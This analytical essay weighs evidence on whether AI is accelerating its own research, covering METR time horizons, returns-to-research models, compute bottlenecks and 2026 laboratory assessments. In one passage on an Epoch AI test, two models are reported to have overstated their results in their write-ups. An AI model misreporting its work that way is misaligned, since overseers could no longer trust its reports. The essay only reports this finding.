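The recent figures rest on few long tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its 2026 set and relied on estimates for the others. Cotra, who works at METR, reported a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The range was wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the benchmark. It spans more than three doublings, or over a year of progress at the current rate. In March 2026, after publishing the 131-day figure, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. By May it was warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

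The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who knows the project would often be much quicker. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

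Newer evidence supports this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

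Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes horizons at 80% reliability from data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. For the same models, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures work out at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

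A gap that large matters a lot to anyone who wants to hand over a day's work, but it doesn't by itself change the ratio, because a horizon that is always 33 times shorter doubles just as often. However, Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, which would put the ratio for real work below the figures in the table. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and 80% is a demanding threshold for everyday requests. If more than a fifth of what employees ask for is impossible or too vague, no model can reach 80% at any task length.

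Even if we could measure a model's horizon perfectly, we would not know how much doubling it is worth. Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length tracks economic value because employers pay people for their time. But a model that does two-hour tasks may be worth far more than twice as much as one that does one-hour tasks if the extra hour lets a company stop supervising it. It may also be worth hardly more if customers mostly have short tasks.

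### Revenue and the wider economy

Revenue is the most direct measure of how much customers value computing. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimated that each doubling of compute had historically brought "maybe one-fifth of a doubling" of the computer industry's revenue. At a ratio of 0.2, a million-fold increase in computing raises revenue only 16-fold, and revenue per unit of computing falls 43% with each doubling. Shulman gave the figure in conversation, without a dataset, so it is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

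Shulman compares this with human labour. If a country's population doubles, its output eventually doubles or more, once it has built enough factories and homes for the extra people. Doubling computing power has raised output much less because computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as the people offices once employed as "computers", but they don't bring in billions of times those people's wages, because extra arithmetic becomes less valuable when everything else stays the same.

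Shulman therefore expects the ratio to rise from one fifth to 1 or beyond as AI learns to do more kinds of work. He finds the low past ratio unsurprising, given how little computing power there was. He estimates that a leading AI chip in 2024 could perform roughly as much computation as a human brain. Adding 10 million of these chips a year to a world of 8 billion people raises the combined computing capacity of brains and chips by about 0.1%.

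The ratio of one fifth also understates how much computing benefited its users. When competition drives down the price of computing, customers keep most of the benefit, which never appears as industry revenue. If these benefits had transformed the whole economy, they should appear in national statistics instead.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) built a model in which whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they replace them easily, companies use more and more computing as it gets cheaper, computing's share of income rises, and growth accelerates. If they don't, computing's share of income shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the inputs that improve slowly hold back growth.

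The model implies six tests on the supply side of the economy. Before an acceleration, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and capital's share of income should approach 100%. Capital goods should get rapidly cheaper, the stock of capital should rise relative to output, and information technology should make up a growing share of that stock. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the paper, reports that productivity growth was slowing and that Nordhaus saw no sign of a break before 2100. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but slowly.

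These results agree with Shulman's low ratio for the past. They are weaker evidence about the future, because a fast-growing industry barely affects national statistics while it is small. An industry that started at 0.1% of the economy and tripled every year would reach 10% in just over four years, but would hardly affect total productivity for most of that time. Nordhaus's data also end before anyone sold large language models.

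### Revenue at AI companies

OpenAI's figures give a very different ratio. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's annualized revenue and its computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 1.9 gigawatts |

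Revenue rose tenfold and capacity 9.5-fold, so the ratio is

log₂(10) ÷ log₂(9.5) = 3.32 ÷ 3.25 = 1.02

At Shulman's historical ratio, the same growth in capacity would have raised revenue by only 57%. Measuring compute in gigawatts somewhat overstates the ratio, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. If computing per watt rose 40% a year, compute grew about 19-fold and the ratio is 0.79, still about four times the historical figure.

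Three yearly figures are too few to establish that this is the rise Shulman predicted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the figures cover the first years of a new product, when revenue can multiply simply because more people hear of it. Some customers may have moved their spending from other software companies to OpenAI, in which case the industry's revenue grew less than OpenAI's. The capacity figure also combines compute for training models with compute for serving customers. Twice as many customers asking the same questions need about twice the serving compute and pay about twice as much, which pushes the ratio towards 1 even if models never improve.

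Higher revenue also leads companies to buy more compute. They order data centres to meet the sales they expect, and investors lend more to a company whose sales are growing. Suppose a company always spends the same multiple of its revenue on computing, at a constant price. Revenue and compute then grow at the same rate, so the ratio of revenue doublings to compute doublings is 1 whether larger models are much more useful to customers or no more useful.

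## When AI does the research: does a ratio above one mean acceleration?

An AI company can spend its revenue on chips and use them to earn more revenue, but only while customers and investors keep paying. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on a different feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research on AI, and that research produces still better AI without new chips.

When AI does all of its own research, progress accelerates if the returns ratio is above 1. Most estimates for AI software are close to 1, and several are above it. But they all come from years when people did nearly all the research and laboratories bought more computing power every year, while the forecast is about AI doing the research with a fixed stock of computers. AI is far better at some parts of research than at others, and even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. Two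 papers from autumn 2026 try to account for these differences and reach somewhat different conclusions.

### Why efficiency and automation are both necessary

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, drops the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under Jones's law, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could do anything a brilliant one can.

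Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can then improve in two ways. It can become more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, meaning the same computers do more work on the tasks it can already do.

Suppose AI gets ever more efficient but never learns a new task. Automated work becomes practically free, people move to the tasks that remain, and those tasks limit progress. The most research that is possible is then

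research ceiling = human research × (human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. At σ = 0, the extra work doesn't help. Tadepalli's main estimate uses σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human research | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
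| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but gets no more efficient. The same computers run the same number of AI workers, spread over more and more tasks. Total research can never exceed what the human staff and this fixed AI staff could do together, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. Each has its own returns ratio, and the lower of the two has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth of AI's efficiency divided by the growth of laboratory staff, both in log points a year:

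0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, the ratio is the number of times the research ceiling doubles for each doubling of staff. This is harder to estimate because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals.

Tadepalli gets around this with METR's time horizon, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. In METR's collection of tasks, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls roughly as T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The capability ratio is

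(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.5

The horizon grows 1.93 log points a year, better software accounts for 0.46 of that growth, and 1 − σ is 0.39. Tadepalli's own figure is 3.45, and the small difference comes from rounding.

The ratio of 3.45 is well above one, but two of its inputs are weak. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The 27 tasks longer than one hour give an exponent of 0.52, which means each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed 0.61 from a model of automation in the whole economy. Replacing either input with its pessimistic value leaves the ratio at about 1.4, but replacing both lowers it to 0.54.

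The assumption about task length is also doubtful. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks that were close in length to its time horizon, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. An experienced researcher may need an hour to choose a good research direction, but that may be harder for AI than a week of programming.

### Why 49% is not a probability

To see how much the uncertain inputs matter, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them at random from ranges based on published evidence. In 95% of the draws, the efficiency ratio was between 0.45 and 2.52 and the capability ratio was between 0.60 and 8.22.

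| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability ratio above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency ratio above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the chance of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published estimates, which describe past AI development, rather than to show how likely each value is. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

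The figure is also close to a half because efficiency is the lower ratio in 80% of draws and its central estimate is almost exactly 1. About half of the draws would fall on each side of 1 whether the evidence was strong or weak. The result therefore depends on whether the central estimate is right, and that estimate is an average of four quite different measurements.

| What the efficiency estimate measures | Weight | Growth, log points per year | Efficiency ratio |
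|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, after removing hardware gains | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train vision models | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on model size | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The average ratio would be 0.92 with equal weights and about 1.26 without the last estimate. There are good arguments for both changes. A laboratory with a fixed stock of computers can't keep training bigger models, so gains that appear only in bigger models may stop. That makes the low estimate more relevant. But the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running models, and only the first estimate measures that.

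Efficiency growth is the largest unknown in the model. In the fifth of draws where it was slowest, progress never accelerated, and in the fifth where it was fastest, progress accelerated 85% of the time. Tadepalli calculates that learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning the other five inputs would remove 24%.

These percentages depend on the ranges, and the range for growth in research input, 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year, seems too narrow. The upper end counts experimental compute as an input, which lowers the efficiency ratio to 0.80. But according to an appendix to the paper, research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. If that is the right input, the ratio is 4.4. Leading laboratories use ideas from the rest of the sector, so deciding whose research to count may matter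 as much as measuring efficiency better.

### How much extra research does better AI supply?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which is the returns ratio, at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural log of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

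The response of research effort to capability is the unknown, and the formula shows how large it has to be:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1, so response > 0.15

Each extra ECI point must therefore make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would have to get 15% more done after switching from one to the other. Behind the threshold is the fact that a doubling of efficiency has to supply a doubling of research effort. (The 15% is in log points. As an ordinary percentage it is nearly 17%, and 4.5 increases of 17% make a doubling.)

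Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual response by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. The best model gained 16 ECI points between those dates, so the fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, because at that rate a doubling of efficiency adds a little under 50% to research effort, and it needs to add 100%.

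Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and in a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third and compute two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per ECI point.

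Another method in the same paper also gives low numbers. It estimates the response by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the value of one ECI point, measured as an equivalent increase in the number of copies of the model being run. Older estimates imply that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. If a laboratory spent 10% of its research budget on running AI, the response would be only 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, it would have to spend between half and all of its budget on running AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low.

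They also think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points might not show such a rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, the recent response would be exactly at the threshold.

Some evidence does suggest that AI's contribution to research is rising. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by autumn, Anthropic staff were informally describing a gain of about 12 times from internal models. A rise from 4 to 12 would meet the threshold if labour were the only input and those models scored no more than about seven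 ECI points higher. If labour had a weight of one third, the limit would be just over two points.

A high response might not last, because AI could speed up some parts of AI development and leave others unchanged. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute for training a model, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost zero. Training efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

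METR has found something similar on a small scale. It let AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Extra spending on AI research had steeply diminishing returns, at least on this task and with the models of mid-2026.

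### Why the two estimates differ

The two papers use nearly the same returns to research, 1.07 and 1, so the disagreement is about how much better AI adds to research effort. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually supplies almost all research if it keeps learning new tasks fast enough. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a doubling of AI efficiency added to research effort between early 2025 and spring 2026, when people still did much of the work.

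The two papers describe different stages, so both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues' spending method gives a result like Tadepalli's when applied to the later stage. If a laboratory spent its whole research budget on running AI, the response would be 0.15 to 0.30, and the product of the three elasticities would be between about 1 and 2, which is near or above the threshold. The loop is weak today mainly because AI makes up a small part of research.

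They also measure efficiency differently. Tadepalli mostly uses the cost of running a model, which determines how many AI workers a laboratory can have, while Cunningham and colleagues use the cost of training one, which determines how capable those workers are. Neither calculation covers much beyond ordinary human-level research. Tadepalli points out that an AI with better judgement than any human researcher would count in the model only as a more efficient worker, though in some forecasts such judgement drives an explosion.

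### Can researchers replace experiments?

Neither paper resolves the largest objection, which is that AI research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers. If the number of AI researchers doubles every few months and the number of computers stays the same, the researchers may have to wait to use them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows how the condition for acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is higher the more easily one can replace the other.

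| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for acceleration with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Returns ratio above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Returns ratio × labour's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as AI improves (β below 0) |

In the middle case, if labour's share is one third, the ratio has to exceed 3. In the last case, no ratio is high enough, because compute limits how far research effort can rise. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since it would let even a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion.

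One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute comes from how laboratories reacted when wages rose relative to the price of compute. If labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other, a laboratory should buy much more compute per employee. The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each 1% rise in relative wages, compute per employee rose 2.58%. This elasticity is far above 1, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

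Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because methods that work in small models can fail in big ones. The input is then the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

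Both results rest on the fact that wages became a smaller share of research spending. Compute became cheaper, and laboratories bought so much more that their total spending on it rose, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But models grew faster than compute prices fell, so a full-sized experiment became more expensive. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments rather than switching to hiring more people, which suggests that people can't replace the experiments.

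The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This gives every company the same number of full-sized experiments every year, although the second version is supposed to measure how laboratories trade such experiments against staff. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with Epoch AI's later finding that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer so much.

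People who expect weaker bottlenecks have several replies. Forethought, for one, argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow along with the number of AI workers. This works if experiments stay the same size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the laboratory uses the better algorithms to build more powerful models, and its experiments have to grow to match. A laboratory with fixed hardware could choose to scale up less, but it would then learn less about the most powerful models.

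AI systems that do research may also learn more from each experiment. If a laboratory can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI became steadily better at such predictions, a fixed amount of compute would support a growing number of useful experiments.

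Cunningham and colleagues also reply that past improvements may have worked best in big models because laboratories knew they would soon have bigger computers and looked for methods to suit them. With fixed hardware, laboratories would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

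Training time is another constraint. A new generation of models can take months to train and can't help with research until training ends. Forethought answers that efficiency gains can shorten training, but a gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for training, a laboratory can have the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

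These replies make the strictest version of the bottleneck less likely, since it requires that researchers never get better at using a fixed amount of compute. They don't show that the elasticity is above 1, and no one has measured how much progress a laboratory makes when its research staff grows but its compute doesn't.

### What laboratories observed in 2026

AI already does part of the research at the leading laboratories, so researchers can look for an acceleration directly. Google DeepMind did not find one at first. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational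 investment.

This fits the idea that the tasks left to people limit progress. If programming takes up half of research time and AI cuts that to nothing, research output at most doubles in the strictest case, and it rises less if people spend much of the saved time checking the AI's work. But the returns ratio can't be worked out from a steadily rising index without figures for research input. The index would also rise steadily if AI had added a lot of research and ideas had become harder to find at the same pace.

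Weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do that at any returns ratio, and the remark included no measurement to compare with the October index.

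Epoch AI (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026) tested one of the tasks that may still depend on people. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

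In Tadepalli's terms, this is evidence about capability. Inventing methods still seems to be part of the human-only share of research, which is a reason to doubt that the 3.45 applies to the most creative work. But the test covers only one method and can't show how quickly that share is shrinking.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published figures on how much their staff use AI. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to AI coding measures input, with no output to compare it with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code is closer to an output, but eight times the code need not mean eight times the discoveries, especially if writing code now takes so little effort that engineers try more ideas that don't work.

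Staff surveys are not much better. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions.

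Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, using Anthropic's version of the ECI as the main measurement. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, which may mean that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

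METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

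Anthropic had been more cautious, saying publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

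A doubled pace is a large change, but it doesn't require the loop to be above the threshold. Suppose the returns ratio is 1 and each doubling of efficiency adds half a doubling of research effort. Growth in staff and compute supplies the rest:

growth of efficiency = growth from staff and compute + ½ × growth of efficiency

Efficiency growth then settles at twice the rate that staff and compute alone would support. The loop is half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, so progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% corresponds to a loop of about this strength, so their paper and METR's finding are compatible.

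Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers for the pace of progress to double. Models improve through better algorithms and bigger training runs. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the estimate to about ten.

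Ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. With a weight of one third on labour, the same speed-up in algorithms would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff reports are too uncertain for the match to confirm the weights.

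Cotra also finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise includes no sign of strong diminishing returns in its summary of METR's conclusions. However, the extrapolation assumes a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger, and a loop that stayed at half strength would level off at twice the old pace. The two would look much the same in their first year, and METR had about a year of data.
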